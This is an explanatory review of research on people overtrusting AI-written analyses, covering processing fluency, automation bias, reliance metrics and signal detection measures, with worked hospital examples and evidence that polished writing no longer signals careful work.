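# Overtrust in AI decision support: judging analysis by fluency and confidence instead of evidence

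## What overtrust is and how polish comes to stand in for evidence

Overtrust means believing an AI output more strongly than its accuracy warrants. In the 1990s, psychologists were studying a closely related problem among pilots using automated cockpit aids. Overtrust has taken a new form now that people ask AI systems for whole written analyses, such as a legal memo or a briefing before a decision. Readers can tell at a glance whether such a document reads well, but usually not whether it is accurate, and they often don't check further.

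Take an invented case. A hospital manager asks an AI system whether to replace appointment letters with text messages, and gets this back:

> **Recommendation: move to text reminders**
>
> **Attendance.** Hospitals that switched to text reminders cut missed appointments by 38%.
>
> **Cost.** A text costs 4p and a letter costs 85p, so the switch will save £210,000 a year.
>
> **Preference.** Patients clearly prefer texts. Fewer than 3% of those surveyed asked to go back to letters.
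>
> **Risks.** The switch carries no significant risks.

Each of these claims looks finished, and each could be wrong in a way that leaves no mark on the text.

| Claim | What the manager sees at once | What she would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | A precise figure | The source: does any study report the 38%, and did those hospitals change anything else that year? |
| Cost | Two prices and a total that seem to fit | The figure: the saving requires about 260,000 letters a year. A hospital that sends 90,000 would save £73,000 |
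| Preference | A firm conclusion with a number behind it | The inference: if the survey went out by text, people without a mobile phone never got the question |
| Risks | A heading for risks, so the coverage looks complete | The omission: some patients have changed their number, or share a phone with relatives |

The middle column lists *surface cues*, features that anyone can see without checking anything. The right-hand column concerns *grounding*, the evidence and reasoning that make a claim true or likely and that a reader could inspect. All four claims might be correct, but the briefing would look the same if they weren't.

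### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, still quotes this definition. Reliance is what she then does. The manager trusts the briefing if she believes it, and relies on it if she cancels the contract for printing letters.

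*Overreliance* means acting on wrong AI advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that it is an action, not a feeling, and gives the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole in it. *Appropriate reliance* means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who rejects all advice never overrelies but also loses the good advice, a failure that Lee and See call disuse.

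It's better to distinguish overtrust from overreliance because either can occur without the other, though Romeo and Conti, like many other writers, treat them as one thing. A manager who seriously doubts an AI's briefing may still act on it because a meeting starts in ten minutes. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise list saving time and reducing workload, along with trust, among the things that drive reliance. Lee and See note that reliance also comes in degrees. The manager might use the briefing's cost figures and ignore its claim about preferences.

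Trust is still worth keeping. Lee and See argue that it guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, as is normal for users of language models.

A person can accept a wrong answer without trusting a tool unreasonably. Suppose a tool gets 95 claims in 100 right and its user knows this. If she accepts all 100, she acts on five wrong claims. These are cases of overreliance but not overtrust, because her belief matches the tool's accuracy. Whether she should have checked depends on *verification cost*, the time and effort needed to find out whether evidence supports a claim. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always finds the error. If an undetected error takes an hour to fix, the expected loss from not checking a claim is 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, so she is right to skip the check. If it takes two working weeks, or 4,800 minutes, the expected loss is 240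 minutes, and skipping the check is hard to defend.

Calling an error over-reliance may also misidentify its cause. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They found that it increased some clinicians' errors on some cases, and that this could happen even when the clinicians said they mistrusted the tool. One mechanism they conjecture involves no deference to the software. It produces many false marks, and the clinician spends so much time dismissing them that she doesn't finish her own search. Someone who called this over-reliance would recommend more scepticism, which wouldn't help.

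### Why easy reading feels like truth

*Processing fluency* is how easy it feels to take something in. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews the experiments that connect it to belief. In the classic experiment, from 1977, Hasher and colleagues had people rate the truth of forty statements, such as "lithium is the lightest metal." In a later session, the same people rated another set of forty, half of which they had heard in the first session. They rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true than the new ones.

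Other things besides repetition make a sentence easier to process. People find a rhyming aphorism truer than a reworded version that doesn't rhyme. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The students judged statements true more often when the letters were blue or red, which stand out on white, than when they were green, yellow or light blue. The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation, compared with about 0.5 for repetition. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) also lists print fonts, handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent as sources of ease.

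This matters for AI briefings because people seem unable to tell why a statement feels easy to process. Reber and Unkelbach report that ease from layout and ease from familiarity have basically the same effect on whether people judge a statement to be true. However, the experiments used single sentences, often about facts the participants didn't know. A manager reading four paragraphs about her own hospital is in a different position, so applying these results to briefings is an inference.

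Taking ease as a sign of truth can be reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) offers a useful comparison. People judge distance partly by sharpness, since farther objects in the same scene look blurrier. The rule fails when visibility changes, so people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days. Fluency seems to work similarly, as a learned rule that depends on its surroundings. In 2007, Unkelbach reversed this rule by training people on easy-to-read statements that were false and hard-to-read statements that were true. Afterwards, they judged hard-to-read statements true more often.

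The *halo effect* is the influence of an overall evaluation on ratings of particular qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version liked him much more (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). They also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as more appealing. To check whether he had simply looked nicer when he was friendly, the experimenters showed the films without sound to 34 other students, and the difference almost vanished.

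The students were unaware of this. Most denied that liking the teacher had affected their other ratings, and those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his appearance and accent had made them like him less. So asking a reader whether a briefing's layout influenced her view of its accuracy is probably useless. Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish a strong halo, where people misjudge qualities in plain view, from a weak one, where they guess at qualities they know little about. The weak kind is enough to mislead a manager who has not opened any of the sources.

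*Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2012), a chapter first published in 2002, gives a more general account called *attribute substitution*, in which people faced with a difficult question often answer an easier one instead. Asked how likely a man is to be an engineer, for example, they report how much he resembles one. The manager would need an afternoon to work out whether the evidence supports the four claims, but she can answer the easier question of whether the briefing resembles a competent analyst's work in seconds. On this account, fluency and the halo effect are two ways people arrive at an easy answer, though none of these early papers tested anything like an analytical report.

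### Automation bias

Research on trust in machines developed separately, in aviation. Alberdi and colleagues credit the phrase *automation bias* to Kathleen Mosier and her co-workers, who were studying pilots in simulated flight. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, describe it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People tend to accept an automated aid's output instead of searching for information themselves. This produces errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid raised no alert, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong directive even though other information contradicts it. When describing their decisions afterwards, the pilots in that study tended to "remember" expected cues that had never been there.

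*Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, gives the clearest early numbers. She had 80 undergraduates track a target on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave six wrong directives. The aided students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did.

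Of the six events without an alert, the aided students missed an average of 2.44, while the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Yet they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that about 82% of its directives were right when 94% were. This is overreliance without overtrust, at least when trust is measured by questionnaire. Within the group, students who guessed a higher rate of wrong directives did make fewer errors of commission (a correlation of −0.44; Skitka's commentary states the reverse, but her table is clear). The aid still improved overall performance, as students with it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

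In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, showing the word "Verify" beside each directive, and telling students in training that they must verify made no difference to errors of commission. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on errors of omission.

### Criteria collapse, in two senses

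*Criteria collapse* means using one overall impression of quality to answer several separate questions, above all whether the evidence supports the claims. This is a descriptive label and not an established term in the research literature. It covers two rather different things.

The halo effect can lead people to judge a document's accuracy by how well it is written. For example, a manager who finds a briefing clear and well organised might also rate it highly for accuracy, because she hasn't judged its accuracy separately.

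She may also demand less evidence. In this case she judges clarity and accuracy separately, but because the briefing looks professional, she accepts a bare "38%" that she would have queried in a colleague's handwritten note. Alberdi and colleagues describe something similar in their mammography work, again as a conjecture. A clinician working alone might recall a patient over a borderline feature. With the software running, she may wait to see whether it marks the feature, and not recall the patient if it doesn't. Because she now requires more evidence to recall a patient, she accepts less evidence that nothing is wrong.

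A reader who confuses clarity with accuracy needs a different remedy from one whose standard for accuracy has slipped. Scoring clarity and accuracy separately on a form might help the first reader, but it won't help the second. Psychologists measure the two problems separately, as sensitivity (how well a person tells correct outputs from incorrect ones) and decision criterion (how much evidence the person requires before accepting an output).

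### What language models changed

Most of the older aids produced an alert, a label or a score. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that as studies of AI-assisted decisions multiplied around 2020, they typically used models that predict one label from a fixed set. A user can trust an output such as "malignant, 0.83" too much, but not because it is well written.

A language model writes polished prose whether or not the content is right. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that models state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, sometimes with citations and an orderly structure that suggest expertise. They give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six non-existent, machine-generated citations. Their position paper offers reasons to expect that readers confuse polish with reliability, but it does not measure how often they do.

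In a more recent medical study, *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked seven endocrinologists to score four AI models' answers to questions based on those of 21 patients with type 2 diabetes. The models did well on factual explanation and poorly on reasoning about medication. Chen and colleagues use the term *fluency illusion* for polished wording that gives an answer more authority than its clinical content deserves. They drew the idea from interviews and ratings, but did not test it by varying the polish while holding the content fixed.

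A little arithmetic shows why even polish tells the reader so little here. Reber and Unkelbach apply Bayes' theorem to fluent statements:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

They calculate it for statements that have become fluent through repetition, and assume that true and false ones become equally fluent. The fluency terms then cancel, leaving P(true), the share of statements that are true to begin with. They therefore defend fluency as a justified guide to truth wherever most of the statements people encounter are true. The same calculation applies to a model that writes its correct and incorrect claims equally well. If 90% of its claims are correct, a smoothly written claim has a 90% chance of being correct, the same chance an informed reader would have given it before reading. Within a document written by such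 a model, the *cue validity* of good prose, meaning how well it separates sound claims from unsound ones, is zero. The manager may be right that the briefing is mostly accurate, but the quality of the writing doesn't help her find any claim that is wrong.

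## How to measure whether people overtrust an AI system

To find out whether its managers overtrust AI briefings, a hospital needs to run an experiment that shows which briefings are wrong, what managers do with those briefings, and what they would have done without them. Counting how often managers follow the briefings isn't enough, because a manager who follows every briefing makes no mistake if every briefing is right. Asking managers how much they trust the tool isn't enough either, because the tool may deserve a high rating.

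### Setting up the experiment

The experimenter begins with tasks that have known answers. For an AI-written analysis, this means splitting the text into separate claims and having experts determine beforehand whether each one is true. Without these answers, the experimenter can count how often people agree with the AI but can't tell how often they should have agreed.

This step is hard with language models because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, their outputs can be partly correct or subjective. "Patients clearly prefer texts" could be true of the patients who answered the survey but false of patients in general, so the experimenter has to specify which is meant or drop the statement. The question of whether the hospital should run a trial first may have no agreed answer. As of 2025, the few studies of reliance on language models mostly asked for true-or-false judgements about factual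 statements, so we learn more from them about factual claims than about judgement calls.

A test of overtrust must include some wrong AI outputs, because if the AI were always right, someone who accepted everything unread would get a perfect score. The errors should resemble those the system really makes, since clumsy planted mistakes would make readers look more vigilant than they are. The test also needs enough errors to estimate how often a reader accepts them. If a reader accepts 4 of 10 false claims, her true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74% (a 95% confidence interval). If she accepts 20 of 50, the range narrows to about 26% to 55%.

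Each person then answers before seeing the AI's output and again afterwards, so that researchers can distinguish the AI's influence from coincidental agreement. If a manager already thought that texts would save £210,000, her agreement with the briefing doesn't show that it influenced her. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives another reason to record the first answer: researchers can then compare the final decisions with those of the person alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of the two.

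Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), who use this design in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, recognise, however, that asking for a first answer changes the task. It makes people think before they see the advice, and designers use this kind of interface step, called *cognitive forcing*, to reduce overreliance. A manager who opens a finished briefing usually hasn't worked out her own answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 collected a first answer. Many published figures may therefore understate overreliance in ordinary use. An experimenter can test for this by showing the AI's output immediately to a separate group.

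Finally, the experimenter should assign people to groups at random and include a group with no AI, because some people would make the same mistakes unaided. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, the unaided students' results linked the aided students' misses to the aid. If the other participants answer twice, the group with no AI should too, because people sometimes change their minds on a second look. Otherwise, the experimenter would attribute every change to the AI.

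### Counting responses to right and wrong advice

The simplest measure of overreliance is the acceptance rate for wrong advice:

Acceptance of wrong advice = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown

This measure doesn't require a first answer from the person, so it suits a reader who goes straight to the briefing. But it also counts cases where the person would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues address this with two ratios, both limited to cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice is correct, but not both.

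*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI gives them correct advice:

RAIR = (first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right) ÷ (first answer wrong, AI right)

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of correct first answers that people keep when the AI gives them wrong advice:

RSR = (first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right) ÷ (first answer right, AI wrong)

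Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose a manager answers 100 yes-or-no questions with these results:

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 12 | RAIR = 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 14 | RSR = 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 |
| Right | Right | 54 | 54 | Neither |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | Neither |

She accepted 16 of the 30 wrong pieces of advice, or 53%, but she had already made the same mistake in 10 of those cases and gave up a correct answer in only 6. Overall, the AI helped her improve from 74 correct answers to 80, although the AI alone got only 70.

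The two ratios have to be read together. Someone who always ignores the AI has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, while someone who always follows it has an RSR of 0 and a RAIR of 1. Someone who follows it at random 30% of the time will average a RAIR of 0.3 and an RSR of 0.7. So if the ratios add up to about 1, the person may not be telling good advice from bad.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their own illustration with 200 people, where RAIR was 0.30 and RSR was about 0.7. Participants switched to the AI's answer in about three cases in ten, whether it was right or wrong. An RSR of 0.7 might look like healthy independence if reported alone. The two rates may not be directly comparable, though, because the questions people first get wrong may be harder than those they first get right.

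The ratios also discard much of the data. In that experiment, each person saw 16 items, and the AI was right on eight and wrong on eight. If half of a person's first answers were right, each ratio would be based on about four cases, so one changed answer would move it by 0.25. Researchers can pool many people to get a stable average, but they can't learn much about any individual from these ratios.

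When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the *weight of advice*:

Weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

Say the manager first guesses that text reminders will save £50,000 a year, reads the briefing's figure of £210,000, and settles on £170,000. Her weight of advice is 120,000 ÷ 160,000 = 0.75. If the true saving is £73,000, the advice moved her from £23,000 below the truth to £97,000 above it. Her weight of advice would still be 0.75 if the briefing had been right. Weight of advice measures reliance, but judging whether that reliance is appropriate also requires knowing the correct answer.

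### Agreement and influence

Researchers often report how frequently people's final decisions match the AI's. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, show how misleading this can be. They reanalysed four medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then gave a final diagnosis. Their *influence index* is the change in agreement with the AI after people see its advice, with an adjustment for agreement by chance:

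Influence index = adjusted agreement (final answer, AI) − adjusted agreement (first answer, AI)

In one study, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in X-rays. In another, twelve radiologists looked for knee lesions in MRI scans. Their final answers agreed with the AI's at almost the same rate, 72% and 71%, but the influence index was 0.27 for the X-rays and zero for the MRI scans.

The radiologists agreed with the AI in 71% of cases, but a rough calculation shows that most of this agreement could have occurred without the AI influencing them. Their first answers were 79% accurate, and the AI was 80% accurate. Two independent judges with those accuracies would both be right in 63% of cases and both be wrong in 4%, so they would agree about 67% of the time.

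The radiologists weren't overrelying on the AI. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer several times as often as they switched. The AI halved the orthopaedists' odds of making an error but barely changed the radiologists' odds. The X-ray study's figures are rough because it involved only seven people and twelve images, or 84 decisions.

More influence isn't necessarily better, since the index also goes up when people follow wrong advice. Campagner and colleagues therefore add a score for *appropriate influence*, which compares the rate of appropriate responses with the rate expected by chance. The score is negative in three of the four studies, including the X-ray study, where the AI clearly helped. This is probably because when a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the clinician's response counts as appropriate only if their confidence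 increases. A radiologist who was already certain can't become more confident, so the negative values don't prove that the advice did harm.

Their *automation bias* score compares how often people abandon a correct answer for wrong advice with how often they keep it. Campagner and colleagues write that a score of 1 corresponds to an RSR of 0, but their formula gives an RSR of 0.5, which means people abandon their correct answer half the time. Treating 1 as a safe limit would therefore mean accepting a lot of overreliance.

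### Comparing belief with accuracy

All of these measures concern behaviour, not belief. To measure overtrust directly, the experimenter asks people how likely each claim is to be correct, from 0 to 100%. The simplest comparison is then:

Average overtrust = average stated confidence − share of claims that are correct

By this measure, Skitka's students undertrusted their aid by 12 percentage points.

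An average can hide errors in opposite directions. *Calibration error* avoids this by sorting the claims into groups with similar confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy inside each group:

Calibration error = sum over groups of (share of claims in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose a reader gives 60 claims a 90% chance of being correct and another 40 claims a 60% chance, and 70% of the claims in each group are correct. She is 20 points too confident about the first group and 10 points too doubtful about the second. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16, or 16 points. Her average confidence is 78%, so comparing it with the 70% of claims that are correct shows only 8 points of overtrust.

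Being well calibrated is a separate ability from spotting errors. If 70% of a tool's claims are correct, a reader who gives every claim a 70% chance of being correct has a calibration error of zero but doesn't know which claims to check. Knowing the tool's overall accuracy still helps them decide whether to check at all.

### Sensitivity and decision criterion

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a person can tell correct claims from incorrect ones and how willing they are to accept claims. It assumes that each claim gives the reader some impression of how well supported it is, and that the reader accepts any claim whose impression is above some threshold. Correct claims seem better supported on average, but some incorrect claims seem better supported than some correct ones, so no threshold separates the two perfectly.

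*Sensitivity* (d') is the distance between the average impressions from correct and false claims. The *decision criterion* (c) is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of correct claims she accepts, and F the share of false claims she accepts. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If d' is zero, she accepts false claims as often as correct ones. c is negative if she accepts claims readily and positive if she demands more evidence.

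Take two reviewers who each judge 50 correct and 50 false claims:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims accepted | 45 (H = 0.90) | 35 (H = 0.70) |
| False claims accepted | 20 (F = 0.40) | 8 (F = 0.16) |
| Accuracy | 75% | 77% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 | 0.52 − (−0.99) = 1.52 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.5 × (1.28 − 0.25) = −0.51 | −0.5 × (0.52 − 0.99) = 0.24 |

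(The table rounds the z values, but the results use the unrounded ones.) The reviewers are almost equally accurate and equally good at telling correct claims from false ones. But A accepts claims on weaker evidence than B does, so A lets 20 false claims through and B lets 8 through. Someone who looked only at accuracy would think it didn't matter which of them reviewed the hospital's briefings.

B passes fewer false claims than A (8 versus 20) but rejects more correct ones (15 versus 5), so which reviewer is better depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If passing a false claim does ten times as much damage as rejecting a correct one, A's mistakes do 20 × 10 + 5 = 205 units of damage and B's do 8 × 10 + 15 = 95. With this set of claims, A does less damage only if rejecting a correct claim is more than 1.2 times as damaging as passing a false one.

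Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that human oversight, which laws and ethical guidelines increasingly demand for high-risk AI, depends on people reliably detecting errors. They propose using signal detection theory to study what affects both sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from correct outputs, and *response bias*, the tendency to report an error given some evidence of one. A problem with either can make oversight fail. Better access to the sources may help a reviewer who can't spot errors, but if she only becomes stricter, she'll reject more correct outputs along with more wrong ones.

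Anyone comparing studies should check what each one treats as the signal. Langer and colleagues treat an error as the signal, so a hit is a detected error, whereas in the table above a hit is an accepted correct claim. Switching between these definitions leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c. Reviewer A's −0.51 becomes +0.51, which means she is reluctant to report errors.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a similar pattern in real data, where AI recommendations lowered people's criterion without significantly changing their overall accuracy.

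People may also apply different thresholds to different claims. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates sensitivity and overall threshold from *myside bias*, the tendency to accept information that fits one's existing views. A manager who already wants to stop printing letters might accept the briefing's claims for that reason. If every test claim favours texts, her bias will look like a generally low threshold, so the experimenter should include claims on both sides.

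The formulas have two limits. If someone accepts all 50 correct claims, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so H becomes 50.5 ÷ 51, or 0.99. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. The formulas also assume that impressions of correct claims vary as much as impressions of false ones, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) calls the equal-variance version. If the spreads differ, a change in threshold alone can alter the calculated d'. Researchers can test this assumption by asking people how confident they are in each decision.

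### How studies go wrong

Many studies ask people to rate their trust on a questionnaire. A rating of six out of seven can't by itself show overtrust or appropriate reliance, because it doesn't measure the tool's accuracy. Raees and Papangelis note that people can report high trust in a system that simply agrees with them. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) treats behaviour as a better guide than self-reported trust to whether reliance is appropriate. Questionnaires still help explain behaviour, for instance by showing that someone followed advice she doubted.

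Another common problem is that the AI makes far more errors in the experiment than it would in real use. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but it was wrong on half of the items they showed participants. They had a good reason, because at a 14% error rate only about two of 16 items would be wrong. But participants who notice the frequent errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, and the study would then understate overreliance.

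The mix of right and wrong outputs also changes which reviewer looks better. Suppose reviewers A and B keep the same acceptance rates but now judge 1,000 claims, of which only 50 are false:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 20 | 8 |
| Correct claims rejected | 95 | 285 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 70.7% |

B still catches 12 more false claims, but she also rejects 190 more correct ones. Her strictness is now better overall only if a false claim does about 16 times as much damage as a needless rejection. Both reviewers would probably become less strict as errors became rarer, so a hospital shouldn't assume that acceptance rates from a test in which half the claims are false will hold at work. It's safer to test at a realistic error rate, with enough people that together they review a useful number of false claims.

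Participants are often a poor match for the people who use AI at work. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Seven experiments simulated the AI. Crowd workers usually lose nothing if they accept a wrong answer, so they have little reason to check, which could exaggerate overreliance. But they also aren't under a manager's time pressure and don't have her knowledge of her own hospital, so it's hard to say whether the results overstate or understate overreliance. Paying participants for correct answers gives them some stake but not expertise. Logs of real chats cover people with real stakes, but they rarely include the correct answers.

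Averages can also hide opposite effects on right and wrong advice. Suppose an experimenter adds a warning that the AI makes mistakes, and tests it on 50 correct and 50 false claims:

| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims accepted | 45 | 35 |
| False claims accepted | 25 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.64 | 0.00 |

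The warning cut overreliance, measured as acceptance of false claims, from 50% to 30%, but people also accepted fewer true claims. Their accuracy did not change, and they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. A study that measured only overreliance would have counted the warning as a success. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance, so at least five measured the first without the second and could have missed a side effect like this on those measures alone.

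Averages over people can mislead in the same way. If half of a hospital's managers accept every claim and the other half reject every claim, their average acceptance rate is 50% for both correct and false claims. The hospital would need each manager's figures to see that half of them need to check more and the other half are rejecting good advice.

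## How finished format and apparent completeness affect checking

Before language models, a report's polish had some cue validity, meaning that it helped readers tell sound reports from unsound ones. Proofreading, consistent figures and a clear layout took hours, and people who put in those hours had often checked their facts too. Analysts who ran out of time for research usually had no time for formatting either.

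Bayes' theorem shows how much that was worth. Suppose that 70% of the reports a manager receives are sound, and that 90% of sound reports and 30% of unsound ones are polished. The chance that a polished report is sound is then:

0.9 × 0.7 ÷ (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.63 ÷ 0.72 = 87.5%

Now suppose that everyone writes with AI, so that 98% of sound reports and 95% of unsound ones are polished. All these inputs are invented, but they show what happens when polish costs almost nothing:

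| | Polish takes effort | Polish is nearly free |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reports that are polished | 90% | 98% |
| Unsound reports that are polished | 30% | 95% |
| Chance that a polished report is sound | 87.5% | 70.6% |
| Chance that an unpolished report is sound | 25% | 48% |

When polish takes effort, a sound report is three times as likely to be polished as an unsound one. When polish takes almost no effort, a sound report is only 1.03 times as likely to be polished, so the manager learns almost nothing from it. If she still gives polish the same weight as before, she puts the chance that a polished report is sound at 87.5%, when it is actually 70.6%. She overtrusts the report by 17 points, even though reports are no worse on average than before. A rough-looking report is still a warning sign, but she will rarely see one because the share of rough reports has dropped from 28% to 3%.

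### Evidence that good writing has stopped tracking good work

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence argued that an action can signal ability if it takes able people less effort than it takes others, because then mostly able people will do it. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this idea on written proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire freelancers for short tasks. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the freelancer had spent on it.

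Before language models came into wide use, employers on a freelancing website favored well-tailored proposals. Raising the tailoring score by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. This preference made sense because tailoring predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. Once language models were widely used, tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired freelancer would finish the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, better-tailored ones tended to involve less effort.

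Galdin and Silbert also estimate that if employers lost the signal entirely, they would hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Both figures come from a simulation, not observed hiring.

Readers can learn to discount a cue that has become easy to produce. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million cover letters on the same website, from before and after it launched the AI tool in April 2023. The link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and it weakened most for employers who had hired recently. It also weakened by 36% for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't see who had used it. The link between a freelancer's reputation score and getting a reply became 22% stronger. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched, so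 the tool may not account for all of these changes.

It isn't clear that a manager would learn as quickly as employers on Freelancer.com. The average job there attracted 51 bids, so an employer could see all the cover letters become well tailored at once. A manager who reads one briefing a week can't make that comparison, and she may not find out for months whether the briefing was right.

In research papers, the old relationship between writing complexity and publication seems to have reversed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They used word patterns in the abstracts to identify papers probably written with AI help, and measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. For papers posted since 2023, they also recorded whether a peer-reviewed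 journal or conference had published each one by June 2024.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with such signs. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Applied to the Bayes example, this means that complex writing in an AI-assisted paper should slightly lower a reader's estimate of its quality.

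Kusumegi and colleagues say that they can't establish cause. Reviewers who recognised AI-style prose and disliked it could have produced this pattern even if the research was no worse. The measures are also imperfect, since long words and sentences aren't the same as polish, publication is a rough measure of quality, and the detection method misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text. Both their data and the Freelancer.com tool predate the models of 2025, which write better and may do better research too.

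### Do people check finished documents less?

If readers still treat polish as a sign of care, they should ask fewer questions about an AI output that looks finished. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, in a report on what it calls the AI Fluency Index. Its researchers took 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 and had a Claude model record which of 11 user behaviours appeared in each. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an *artifact*, meaning a document, a piece of code, an app or something similar. Users behaved differently in those conversations:

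| What the user did | Conversations with artifacts compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

People who asked for artifacts gave more instructions but did less visible checking. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points, so the three drops in checking are probably not just noise. A lack of back-and-forth can't explain them either, because users refined artifacts more than other outputs, and across the whole sample, conversations where users refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to include a question about Claude's reasoning.

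Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished, but it also gives two explanations that don't involve overtrust. Precision may matter less for many artifacts, such as the design of a web page. Users may also check outside the chat, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The biggest drop may also occur because someone who states her goal, format and examples at the start leaves less context missing, so she has less to point out later.

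The data can't separate these explanations, because users chose what to ask for rather than being assigned a finished document or a plain reply. The company that sells the product also supplied the data and used its own model to classify it. The sample includes only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out a manager who asks for a briefing, copies it into an email and closes the window, though she is the person most likely to have checked nothing. A better test would give people the same claims either as plain chat or as a formatted document, and count every check they made, inside or outside the chat.

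Users' accounts of how they judge answers fit the idea that format matters. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, had 15 people work through hiring, financial or legal tasks with a chatbot, while a hidden experimenter sometimes planted flaws in its answers. The participants put most weight on accuracy and on whether they could verify an answer, but they also said that structure, clarity and tone affected how reliable it seemed. One said that bullet lists were better than text. Another lost trust over misused legal terms, while recognising that translation might be to blame.

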